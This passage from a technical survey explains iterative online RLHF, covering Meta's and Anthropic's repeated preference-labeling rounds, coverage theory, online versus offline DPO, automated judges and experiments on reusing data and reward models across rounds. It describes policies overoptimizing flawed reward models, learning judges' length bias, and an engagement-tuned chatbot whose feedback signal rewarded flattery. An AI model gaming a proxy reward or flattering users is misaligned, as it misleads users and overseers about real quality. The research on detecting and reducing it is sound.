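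They had two sets of helpfulness comparisons when the weekly rounds began. The first contained 44,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model, which had 52 billion parameters. The second contained 52,000 comparisons of better responses, which they had selected using best-of-n, usually with n = 16. Over about five weeks, they collected 22,000 more comparisons from a succession of RLHF policies. In each round, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they often used several policies at once to write responses.

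The new comparisons added responses at the upper end of the quality range, at least as measured by the final reward model. That model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 74% for responses from the starting model, 70% for best-of-n responses and 67% for responses from the RLHF policies. It had trained on all three kinds, so the decline fits the idea that better responses are harder to compare.

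Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the new comparisons to one trained without them. Bai and colleagues point out that this could also be because the newer policy had about 20% more data and improved training settings. For example, its reward model could read 2,048 tokens of a conversation instead of 1,024.

They therefore ran a controlled experiment with two new policies, using the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons for each. The first policy's reward model was trained only on comparisons from the starting model, while the second policy's was trained on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so neither the amount of data nor the settings can explain the whole gain.

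The experiment doesn't show how much the weekly rounds contributed on their own, because the mixture included best-of-n comparisons as well as those from RLHF policies. The researchers suspect that their crowdworkers got better during the project, partly because the researchers kept working with those who wrote the most sophisticated conversations. If so, the later comparisons may have been more useful partly because better labelers made them. Holding the dataset size fixed does not rule this out.

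### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Meta used the same approach with far more data. It collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Labelers wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better their choice was. Meta trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, rather than a new one for every batch. For the first four, it sampled several responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one that the reward model scored highest. For the fifth, it also used PPO.

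Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Accuracy generally rose with more data and with larger models, and had not leveled off by the end. The final reward model for helpfulness was only 63.2% accurate on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons. Its accuracy ranged from 80.7% when the labeler had called one response significantly better to 54.7% when the labeler had called it negligibly better or was unsure.

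As the policy improved, more of the new comparisons were close calls, which can lower accuracy on new batches even if the reward model hasn't changed. Meta used four ratings: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". If a batch were split evenly among them, the accuracies reported in *Llama 2* would average 66.0%. If 40% of the comparisons were rated "negligibly better" and each of the other ratings had 20%, the average would be 63.7%.

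Accuracy can also vary between batches for other reasons. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a replication of the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, tested a 1-billion-parameter reward model on different batches of the original comparisons and found an accuracy of 50.8% on one batch and 77.1% on another. Random error would explain little of this gap if the test sets were large. With 1,000 comparisons, the number Meta held out from each batch, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

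Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, although the last version still won more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators judging helpfulness preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat model on 36% of prompts and ChatGPT on 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% a tie.

Later versions had more data, newer data, better reward models and eventually a different training algorithm. *Llama 2* includes no controlled experiment like Anthropic's to separate these effects, so the progress from one version to the next can't be attributed to fresh comparisons alone.

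### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The most detailed recent account, also from Meta, is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight by April 2025. The goal was to increase engagement, meaning how often and how much people used the chatbot.

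After each deployment, the team filtered the new conversations for privacy and safety and removed near-duplicates. To keep the rest varied, the team capped each character's share at 3% of the conversations and required at least 10% to be opening turns. For static data, annotators then read existing conversations and ranked possible replies by how engaging they were. For interactive data, they chatted with a character and judged its replies after each turn.

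The team retrained its reward models on the accumulated comparisons and used those models to train the next policy. It then ran a seven-day test in which a random group of users, typically 10% of traffic, got the new model and another group of the same size kept the current one.

Before the launch, human judges preferred each version tested to its predecessor in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. These small gains added up, and the model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh.

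After the launch, seven of the eight new versions increased engagement. Nie and colleagues measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user was active, and depth, the average use among people who used the chatbot at all. The 11th version raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and the 14th raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The 12th left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%, which the team attributes to overoptimization.

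Some of these gains did not come from comparisons. Letting the chatbot generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in the ninth version, and the tenth gained another 2.1%, mainly by generating images without being asked. A separate test of the reinforcement learning step gives better evidence that fresh data matter. Starting from one checkpoint, the team trained one policy on prompts from the latest model's conversations and another on prompts from older models' conversations. The first had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. However, this test varied the prompts, not the comparisons used to train the reward model.

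Higher engagement also doesn't show that users were better off. The team found, for example, that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery was common, so a model that predicted thumbs-up would reward flattery. The team used these predictions to help select fine-tuning examples, but not as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### How well reward models predicted the next batch

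Nie and colleagues also tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. The table gives the models' accuracy, in percent, on static data. Each model trained on all data available up to the date in its row.

| Reward model | Sept. 23 batch | Oct. 18 batch | Nov. 18 batch | Dec. 29 batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 23 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
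| Oct. 18 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 67.2 |
| Nov. 18 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 | 72.0 |
| Dec. 29 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.6 |

The reward models' accuracy rose from 65.2% to 74.6% on all data and from 57.3% to 65.0% on interactive data. The team presents this as steady progress, but most of the rise occurred because later models had trained on comparisons from more of the data the test covers. On the September batch alone, accuracy on static data rose by only 1.7 points.

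The reward models were much worse at predicting the next batch. Their accuracy on it was 57.2%, 55.7% and 61.9% for static data, and 50.3%, 51.0% and 54.6% for interactive data, where guessing would give 50%. The batches were only four to six weeks apart.

In the static data, a growing share of close calls can't explain this, because every reward model that had trained on a batch was more than 71% accurate on held-out comparisons from that batch. Changes in the guidelines are also unlikely to be the main cause, since the team kept them mostly constant. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences.

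Alternatively, the reward models may have learned clues that worked for only one batch. The responses came from a changing pool of models, and some were rewrites produced with special prompts. If one source usually won in a given batch, a reward model could do well by recognizing that source's style, which would help little once the pool changed. Nie and colleagues did not test this. The explanation matters for choosing round length, because more frequent rounds would help with a real shift in the policy's responses but not with clues that come from how the developer builds the pairs.

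The team also tested whether several labels per comparison are worth paying for. Three annotators labeled each pair in a sample of user conversations. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair was 71.0% accurate on held-out pairs where all three annotators agreed. A model trained only on unanimous pairs did no better, at 70.9%.

Repeated labels were more useful for testing than for training. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, training on single labels improved accuracy by 4.1 points over the starting reward model. With one random label per test pair, the measured improvement was only 1.2 points, so a developer could have concluded that the round had achieved almost nothing. A small test set with three labels per pair may be a good use of a labeling budget, even if the training data have only one. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks with factual answers may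 need stricter agreement in training too.

Working in rounds also lets a developer collect comparisons that target a specific problem. Meta's chatbot often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model gave English responses higher scores. The team collected extra comparisons to correct this and added fine-tuning examples based on failures in real conversations. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

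### What other developers have disclosed

Few developers have published this much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes repeated updates to preference data and reward models as normal in production and a single pass as rare, but it gives no schedules or results. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Developers also haven't disclosed what share of the preference data for the latest models comes from people rather than AI.

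*LLM-Auction* (2025) describes a similar loop for a language model that includes advertisements in its responses. The developer freezes and deploys the model, retrains the reward model on users' reactions, and then trains the language model against the updated reward model. User reactions are cheaper than paid comparisons, but they can be misleading, as Meta found with thumbs-up.

Many teams don't collect new comparisons because of the cost. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly described training recipe, uses an existing open reward model to score the policy's current responses. It takes prompts from Anthropic's published comparisons but doesn't use the labels in policy training. The training is on-policy, but the recipe never updates the reward model on the new responses, so the method is not online RLHF in the sense used here.

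Other researchers update the reward model without asking people for more labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates two policy updates with one reward-model update. The reward model's new training data come partly from comparing the policy's responses at different stages and partly from the original reward model's labels. The policy did better with both kinds of data than with either alone. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model during policy training, using the policy's responses and the reward model's own scores for them.

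These methods avoid the cost and delay of human labeling, and they can help a reward model adapt to a new style of response. However, if the reward model already scores long answers above accurate ones, labels based on its scores will tend to repeat that bias. Human comparisons of the same responses could correct it.

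## Why comparisons of the current model's outputs help

Comparing the policy's current responses can help in two ways. The new labels train the reward model on the kind of response it now has to score. The responses are also better training examples for the policy, because it is likely to write similar ones again. Experiments that separate these effects suggest that much of the early gain comes from the responses, and that a developer can get it even when a fixed reward model labels them.

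### What one more label is worth

Suppose a policy answers household questions, and people care only about whether a response addresses the question and whether its facts are right. The starting model's responses are often off-topic. In 98 of the first 100 comparisons, only one response addresses the question. In the other two, both address it, but only one has its facts right.

A reward model can learn from these comparisons that addressing the question matters, but it learns very little about how much getting the facts right matters. By the formula for the Bayesian linear head, its uncertainty about a feature is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons in which the responses differ in that feature. This uncertainty is 0.10 for addressing the question and 0.71 for getting the facts right.

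After some training against this reward model, nearly all of the policy's responses address the question. Good responses now differ from mediocre ones only in factual accuracy, which the reward model judges only slightly better than chance. Another 100 comparisons of the starting model's responses would include about two that test facts, which would lower the uncertainty to 0.50. If half of the comparisons of the current policy's responses test facts, 100 of them would lower it to 0.14. Reaching 0.14 with the starting model's responses would take 2,500 comparisons.

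This fits Bai and colleagues' finding at Anthropic that reward models became less accurate when both responses scored highly. The advantage depends on the policy's responses still differing from each other, because a label comparing two nearly identical answers is mostly noise.

### The coverage argument

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. For offline RLHF with a pessimistic score, they prove that

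J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2b · √(vᵀH⁻¹v)

Here J is a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty, π* is the policy with the highest J, and π̂ is the policy that training produces. The vector v is the difference between the average features of π* and those of a reference policy, usually the starting model. H, the matrix from the Bayesian linear head, adds up the feature differences in the training comparisons. The constant b grows with the number of features and the range of the rewards.

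The offline data must therefore cover the direction from the starting model to the best policy. In the household example, suppose the best policy addresses the question 50 percentage points more often than the starting model and gets its facts right 90 points more often. With the first 100 comparisons, the square root is 0.64, and facts account for almost all of it. Adding 100 comparisons from the current policy lowers it to 0.13.

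Pessimism already weakens this requirement. Xiong and colleagues argue that without pessimism, the data would have to cover every kind of response, because the policy could learn to produce any response that the reward model overrates.

Online sampling can remove the requirement on the starting data. One response in each pair comes from the best policy so far, and the other comes from a policy chosen to differ from it where the reward model is most uncertain, within a limit on KL divergence. Each label reduces the uncertainty in the direction it tests, so with d features, large uncertainties can occur only a limited number of times. The procedure therefore gets within any chosen distance of the best policy, whatever data the developer started with.

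The theorem isn't practical for setting a labeling budget, because the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of reward-model features. For 4,096 features, that square is about 17 million. The guarantee also depends on deliberately choosing responses whose rewards are uncertain. If the second response comes from the starting model instead, the theorem still requires initial data with reasonable coverage, although the new comparisons add to that data.

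*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to preferences that no single score can represent, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper's bound includes a coverage coefficient, which measures how much larger the squared error in predicted preferences can be on the best policy's responses than on the data. If the coefficient is 100 times larger, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons.

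They argue that the coefficient is probably enormous for language models. During Anthropic's RLHF training, the policy moved more than 25 nats from its starting point, so a typical response was tens of billions of times more likely under the new policy than under the starting model. The divergence between the 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma chat model was 456 nats. This evidence is indirect, because the coefficient depends on errors in predicted preferences, and a reward model may judge an unfamiliar wording correctly. Still, these divergences make it risky to assume that an old dataset covers what a new policy will write.

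### How much of the gain needs new labels?

Anthropic and Meta changed several things between their rounds, so their results cannot show whether comparisons of the current model's outputs helped. Xiong and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, using a 3-billion-parameter policy and labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model. They trained the offline DPO version on 77,000 comparisons of responses from an early model. The online version started with 25,000 of those and added 52,000 comparisons of the policy's own responses over three rounds, so both versions used the same number of gold labels.

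They also tested an iterative method that uses no new gold labels. It trains a reward model on the offline comparisons, then repeatedly samples from the latest policy, labels the samples with that reward model and runs DPO on them.

| Method | Gold reward | Win rate against offline DPO | Gold reward on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 50% | 1.71 |
| Rounds with the reward model's labels | 2.59 | 63% | 2.41 |
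| Rounds with new gold labels | 2.67 | 67% | 2.46 |

Rounds with new gold labels raised the gold reward by 0.52, while rounds with the reward model's own labels raised it by 0.44. Most of the gain didn't require new information about what the judge prefers. This split is approximate because the two methods also select their samples differently. The gap might widen with more rounds, as the policy moves further from the reward model's training data.

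Working in rounds helps partly because it makes good responses easier to find. One way to sample from the ideal policy is to draw responses from the starting model and keep each with a probability that rises steeply with its score. If the best response scores 1 point above a typical one and the KL penalty strength is 0.1, this method keeps about one response in 22,000. Xiong and colleagues show that splitting the process into 11 stages, each starting from the previous stage's policy, raises the share kept at each stage to about 40%.

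### Why training on old responses falls short

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of the responses alone. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs in four public datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

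The offline policies trained directly on these labels. For the online policies, the team used the same labels to train a preference model, which predicts the better of two responses. This model then labeled new pairs of responses from the policy throughout training. The preference model received no new labels, so "online" here means only that the responses came from the current policy. Both kinds of policy used IPO, a method related to DPO that pushes the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses toward a fixed target.

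At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Both eventually overoptimized. Tuning doesn't explain the difference, because the team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. The online policies also had no more information about the gold model's preferences. Tang and colleagues therefore tested five other explanations.

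The online policy might benefit from better coverage, meaning that it trains on more varied responses. To test this, the team saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, these pairs would have reproduced the online run. After shuffling, they were little better than the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where the new policy came close to the online one. Performance fell only when the shuffling was heavy, so a pair seems to be most useful while the policy is still likely to write similar responses. This is consistent with the coverage theorem, which is about what a reward model learns from labels, because the preference model stayed the same in this test.

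**Data quality.** The original responses might have been too poor. To test this, the team sampled new pairs from a finished online policy, which wrote much better responses, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. In theory, the trained policy should have been better than the one that wrote the data, but the theory assumes that any response could appear in the data.

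A policy can rank two responses by which one has gained more probability relative to the starting model. The separate preference model ranked responses more accurately than the policies did, which could explain part of the online advantage. But online policies wrote better responses than offline policies even though they ranked the original pairs no better than chance, while offline policies ranked about 60% to 70% of them correctly. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

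Offline training improved the ranking while lowering the probability of both the winning and the losing responses. If the winner becomes 10 times less likely and the loser 100 times less likely, the policy ranks the pair better but is less likely to write either response. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse and which the dataset doesn't label. During online training, the policy soon samples some of those responses, so the preference model can correct it.

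The gap between online and offline training might have come from IPO's loss function, which focuses on the contrast between winner and loser. When the team replaced it with a loss that only imitates the winner, online training kept its advantage on two of the three datasets tested, but offline training did at least as well on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, training on the shuffled online data matched online training, so coverage does seem to explain the gap here.

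Most of the policies had 770 million parameters. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled online data narrowed much faster on two of three datasets. The order of examples may therefore matter less for larger policies, but these experiments don't show whether the gap would close at the size of current models.

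Tang and colleagues then varied which policies wrote the two responses in each offline pair. Offline training worked best when at least one response came from the model that training starts from. A bigger contrast between the responses did not reliably help. The team concludes that offline training can overcome much of its disadvantage if the developer keeps updating the data, which effectively makes the training online.

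### A recipe for iterated DPO

*RLHF Workflow* applies this idea to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Its iterated DPO alternates between sampling from the policy and running DPO:

1. Fine-tune the base model on instructions to get the starting policy.
2. Train a reward model on public preference data. It serves as the judge and stays fixed from then on.
3. Take 20,000 new prompts and sample several responses to each from the current policy, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. (A lower temperature makes the sampling less random. The paper gives the number of responses as 8 in one place and 16 in another.)
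4. Score the responses with the judge. Make the best one the winner and the worst one the loser, and drop the pair if they are identical.
5. Add the new pairs to those from earlier rounds and run DPO for two passes over the data. Start from the latest policy, but keep measuring the KL penalty from the starting policy.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been three rounds, then use a validation set to choose the best policy.

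Starting each round from the latest policy halved the training time without making the results noticeably worse.

Pairing the best response with the worst gives a clearer signal than pairing two at random. If the scores of eight responses are normally distributed, the best and worst are on average 2.8 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for a random pair. However, pairing the extremes also selects for the judge's errors, since an overrated response is more likely to come first and an underrated one last.

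The table shows win rates, in percent, on two sets of test prompts. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 as the judge and adjusts for response length. Arena-Hard uses harder prompts and does not adjust for length.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Iterated DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Iterated DPO with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 |
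| Iterated DPO with a different judge | 20.7 | 24.3 |

Iterated DPO beat offline DPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.7 on Arena-Hard, while scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed little. But the offline policy was trained on a different public dataset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of online data. The experiments by Xiong and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues are better evidence that the source of the responses matters.

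### What automated labels save and what they risk

Automated labels make this recipe affordable. In each round, the judge scores 160,000 responses, eight per prompt. Human annotators would have to make 20,000 comparisons per round even if they read only two responses per prompt. An automated judge avoids that expense and the wait for a data company.

Both *RLHF Workflow* and Xiong and colleagues suggest that these labels are useful because a reward model generalizes better than a policy trained on the same data. Judging a response may be easier than writing one. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model ranked new responses more accurately than the policies did, which fits this explanation.

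The risk is that the policy learns the judge's biases. In *RLHF Workflow*, replacing the judge with an older reward model, UltraRM-13B, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.3% to 20.7%, below the offline policy's. UltraRM's scores correlated more with response length (0.19, compared with 0.06 for the original judge), and the policy trained with UltraRM wrote responses about 14% longer.

Even with the original judge, responses became much longer than the starting policy's. Subtracting 0.001 per character from the score shortened them by 42%. The penalty raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered it on Arena-Hard, possibly because Arena-Hard rewards length. A developer who checked only one of these benchmarks could misjudge the penalty.

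A benchmark can also favor the same responses as the judge. By the paper's count, GPT-4 labeled about 60% of the comparisons in the judge's training data, and people labeled about a third. GPT-4 also decided the winners on AlpacaEval 2, so some of the measured gain may reflect GPT-4's preferences more than people's.

More rounds of training also don't correct the errors of a fixed reward or preference model. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate on the online policy's pairs during training. Xiong and colleagues accordingly treat a reward model's labels as a fallback for when human feedback is unavailable.

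### Refreshing the reward model without new labels

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) try to keep the reward model up to date without collecting more human labels. They first run ordinary RLHF on 10,000 comparisons. They then sample ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts from the trained policy, use these samples to retrain the reward model, and train a new policy from the original starting point.

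The more successful version creates new comparisons by majority vote. A smaller language model groups responses that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the ten responses, its highest-scoring response becomes the winner, and a random response from another group becomes the loser. Otherwise, the method skips the prompt.

The other version adds a training term instead of creating comparisons. The term encourages the reward model to represent two responses to the same prompt by what they have in common and to ignore superficial differences. This assumes that both responses contain the same relevant information, which is doubtful when one is right and the other wrong.

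Lang and colleagues tested both versions on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With simulated judges, the win rate against an older OpenAI model was 46.8% for ordinary PPO, 50.2% for majority voting and 49.1% for the other version. In the human evaluation, the win rates were 55.1%, 57.4% and 56.5%, respectively. With 805 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the human results are only weak evidence of an improvement.

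The majority-vote labels agreed with the simulated judge only 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the reward model chose between two responses and 52% when the policy itself did. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the new comparisons may strengthen a preference for length.

Majority voting works best for questions with a definite answer. When the prompt asked for synonyms of "tenacious", 70% of the responses fell into one group, so the prompt was accepted. When it asked which fruit to add to a salad, only 20% did, so it was rejected. The reward model therefore gets few new comparisons for open-ended prompts, where human preferences are hardest to replace. And if the policy makes the same factual mistake in most of its responses, majority voting rewards the mistake.

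### When older or mixed data does as well

If the coverage argument is right, fresh responses should add little when the existing data already include the best ones. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 study led by Tajwar that found no clear advantage for online methods in that situation.

Fresh responses can also be less useful when the policy is still weak. If it solves a mathematics problem 1% of the time, eight samples include a correct solution for about 8% of such problems. For the rest, the developer can only compare wrong answers, while a dataset from a stronger model may contain correct ones.

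*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that whether on-policy pairs work better than pairs from other models depends on the model being trained. It trained Llama 3, Zephyr and Phi-2 for two rounds, with every combination of the two sources. In some cases, training on on-policy pairs failed. The paper's explanation is that a policy first has to learn the basic preferences, and other models' responses can work better for this. After that, it benefits more from refining its own responses. By this account, Llama 3 was ready for on-policy pairs from the start, Zephyr was ready after a round on other models' responses, and Phi-2 was not ready in any of the tests.

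The benefit of on-policy data also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy data worked better for mathematics and coding, while data from other models worked better for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and personal recommendations. This may be because a policy can improve at mathematics by learning which of its own attempts fail, but rarely samples a writing style it hasn't already learned. In the same experiments, a balanced mixture of the two consistently did better than either alone.

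## What to carry over from one round to the next

A developer who begins a second round already has a set of comparisons, a reward model and a trained policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested which of these to reuse. They got the best results by keeping every comparison and restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model. Reusing the old reward models added little when the models were very small, but helped more when they were larger.

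### Four rounds with a simulated judge

The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on example answers. The gold model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model that Coste and colleagues had used. Each round went as follows:

1. The previous round's policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold model labels the better one.
3. A new reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, trains on the comparisons for five passes. It starts from the same base model every time.
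4. The policy trains against the reward for 6,000 PPO steps.

Wolf and colleagues ran each setting for four rounds with eight random seeds, except for one setting that used four seeds. Each seed took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, which helps explain why the models are small.

The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, a hundredth of the value that Coste and colleagues combined with their ensembles. It reduced the average reward of a policy 200 nats from its starting point by just 0.02. These policies had little to keep them from overoptimizing except the quality of the reward model, so the experiment is a severe test of it.

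### Comparing the whole spread of scores

Researchers usually track overoptimization by comparing the mean proxy reward with the mean gold reward. The means can match even when the proxy reward is far too high for a few responses, and training reinforces those responses most.

Suppose the gold model gives five of ten responses a score of 0 and the other five a score of 2, while the proxy gives nine of the ten a score of 0 and the remaining one a score of 10. Both sets of scores average 1, but a policy trained against the proxy will move toward the response that scored 10, whose gold score is at most 2.

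To detect such differences, Wolf and colleagues first rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because shifting or stretching all the scores doesn't change which policies a reward model ranks higher. In the example, the gold scores become −1 and 1, and the proxy scores become −0.33 and 3. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions by how close together their values lie:

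MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 · average k(p, g)

Here p and p′ are proxy scores, g and g′ are gold scores, and k is a function that equals 1 for identical scores and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With k(a, b) = e^(−(a−b)²/2), the example gives 0.821 + 0.568 − 2 · 0.552, or about 0.28.

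When the team kept all comparisons and restarted the policy each round, the MMD fell early in policy training as the policy's responses came to resemble those in the reward model's training data. It then rose as the policy moved further away. This happened in all four rounds and was fastest in the first.

MMD ignores which response received which score. If the gold model scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the proxy scores them 3, 2 and 1, the two distributions are identical, although the proxy ranks the responses backward. A low MMD is therefore not enough to show that a reward model is good. In the fourth round, reward models trained on only the latest comparisons had a consistently low MMD but led to lower gold rewards than those trained on all the comparisons.

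### Which comparisons to keep

The team compared three training sets for the reward model: every comparison so far, only the latest 1,000, or a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds. In each case, the policy restarted from the original fine-tuned model and trained only against the newest reward model.

| Round | All comparisons | Latest only | Equal sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
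| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total used in training | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Keeping all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward. Its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats from the starting model and was already present in the second round. The equal sample did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, and all three methods did much better than a single round of training. Beyond about 200 nats, gold reward fell below zero for the first-round policies but stayed positive for the fourth-round ones.

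The result for the latest comparisons is useful evidence about online data in general. In both the first and fourth rounds, the reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons and the policy started from the same place. The main difference was which policy had written the responses, and that was enough to prevent the collapse. However, this setting had only four seeds.

The number of comparisons seems to matter more than the mixture, which helps explain why keeping everything works. A restarted policy begins by writing responses like those in the first round, so old comparisons might help by covering those responses. But the equal sample covers them too, and it gained little. Wolf and colleagues also tried a sample in which each prompt appeared exactly once, which made only a modest difference.

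Keeping the comparisons from every round may help less when a developer has more data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With 1,000 per round, only the reward models trained on all comparisons reached 2,000. Under the scaling law proposed by Aouad and colleagues, quadrupling the data raises the attainable gain by about 10% when starting from 1,000 comparisons and by about 6% when starting from 100,000. However, that law assumes that one fixed model wrote all the responses.

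Keeping all earlier comparisons takes 2.5 times as much reward-model training over four rounds as using only the newest ones. For k rounds of equal size, the ratio is (k + 1)/2, or 7.5 for 14 rounds. Both approaches need the same 4,000 labeled comparisons here, and with human labelers, the cost of labeling is usually the larger concern.

Developers have generally kept their old data, as in the recipe from *RLHF Workflow*. According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta began Llama 2 with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the data mixture throughout. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, which generates its labels automatically, the reward model got slightly worse when it was updated on only the new comparisons between policy versions.

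Human comparisons can go out of date if a developer changes the labeling guidelines between rounds. Some old labels will then contradict new ones, and a reward model trained on both will learn a compromise between the two standards. Simulated comparisons don't have this problem because the gold model applies the same standard in every round, so the experiment doesn't show when to drop outdated human data.

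### Pool the data or combine the reward models?

After four rounds, a developer also has four reward models. Wolf and colleagues compared using only the newest with three ways of combining them: taking their mean score, taking their minimum score, and averaging their weights into one model, as in WARM. These reward models were trained on comparisons from different rounds, whereas the members of the ensembles discussed earlier usually shared one dataset.

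This lets the developer compare ensembling with adding data. In the fourth round, the developer has 4,000 labels either way. They can train one reward model on all of them, or train four reward models on 1,000 each and combine the scores.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, pooling the data worked better than averaging the models' scores or weights. Neither kind of averaging did better overall than using the newest reward model alone, although there were some differences at medium distances from the starting model. All the methods performed similarly up to a distance of about 50 nats.

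One likely reason is that the older members were not trained on examples of the current policy's mistakes. Suppose the first-round policy learned to repeat a stock phrase, which the first reward model scores 5 points too high. The three later models were trained on comparisons of such responses and score them correctly. The mean of the four scores is still 1.25 points too high, while the newest model alone has no error. If the policy learned a mistake only in the third round, three of the four members may not have been trained on the relevant comparisons.

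Taking the minimum of the members' scores would remove the error in this example, because one accurate member is enough to bring the score down. But this depends on the members having comparable zero points, and Wolf and colleagues' formulas combine the scores without aligning them.

Every approach improved with 160-million-parameter reward models, but the mean and the minimum improved most, and by the fourth round they came close to the result from pooled data. Perhaps a larger model learns enough from 1,000 comparisons to be a useful ensemble member. Two model sizes are too few to show whether combining reward models would overtake pooling at the sizes developers use.

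Combining scores also shifts the extra compute from training to scoring. An ensemble of all rounds' reward models needs one scoring pass per response in the first round and four in the fourth. If each round's policy writes the same number of responses, the ensemble does 2.5 times as much scoring over four rounds as a single model would, the same ratio as for training on pooled data. Averaging the models' weights avoids the extra passes, but the averaged model did not beat the newest one.

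A developer doesn't have to choose between the two. Several reward models could each train on all 4,000 comparisons and differ only in their random seeds, although Wolf and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Where the next policy starts

Restarting the policy each round discards the previous round's policy training. After four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps, the developer has run 24,000 steps, but the final policy has been trained for only 6,000. The earlier policies contribute only through the comparisons of their responses. Anthropic nevertheless restarted its policies in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Wolf and colleagues cite as the precedent.

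They compared this with continuing from the last policy and with interpolating between weights. In the interpolation, the next round starts from

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous trained policy

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the second round starts halfway between the original model and the first trained policy. The fourth starts from a mixture of 12.5% original model, 12.5% first policy, 25% second and 50% third. Setting η to 1 means continuing from the last policy.

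Restarting the policy each round worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimized again in the second round, and their mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted but used the same kind of equally sampled data improved in every round, so the data cannot explain the failure. Interpolation improved steadily on average but did not catch up with restarting, and the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover.

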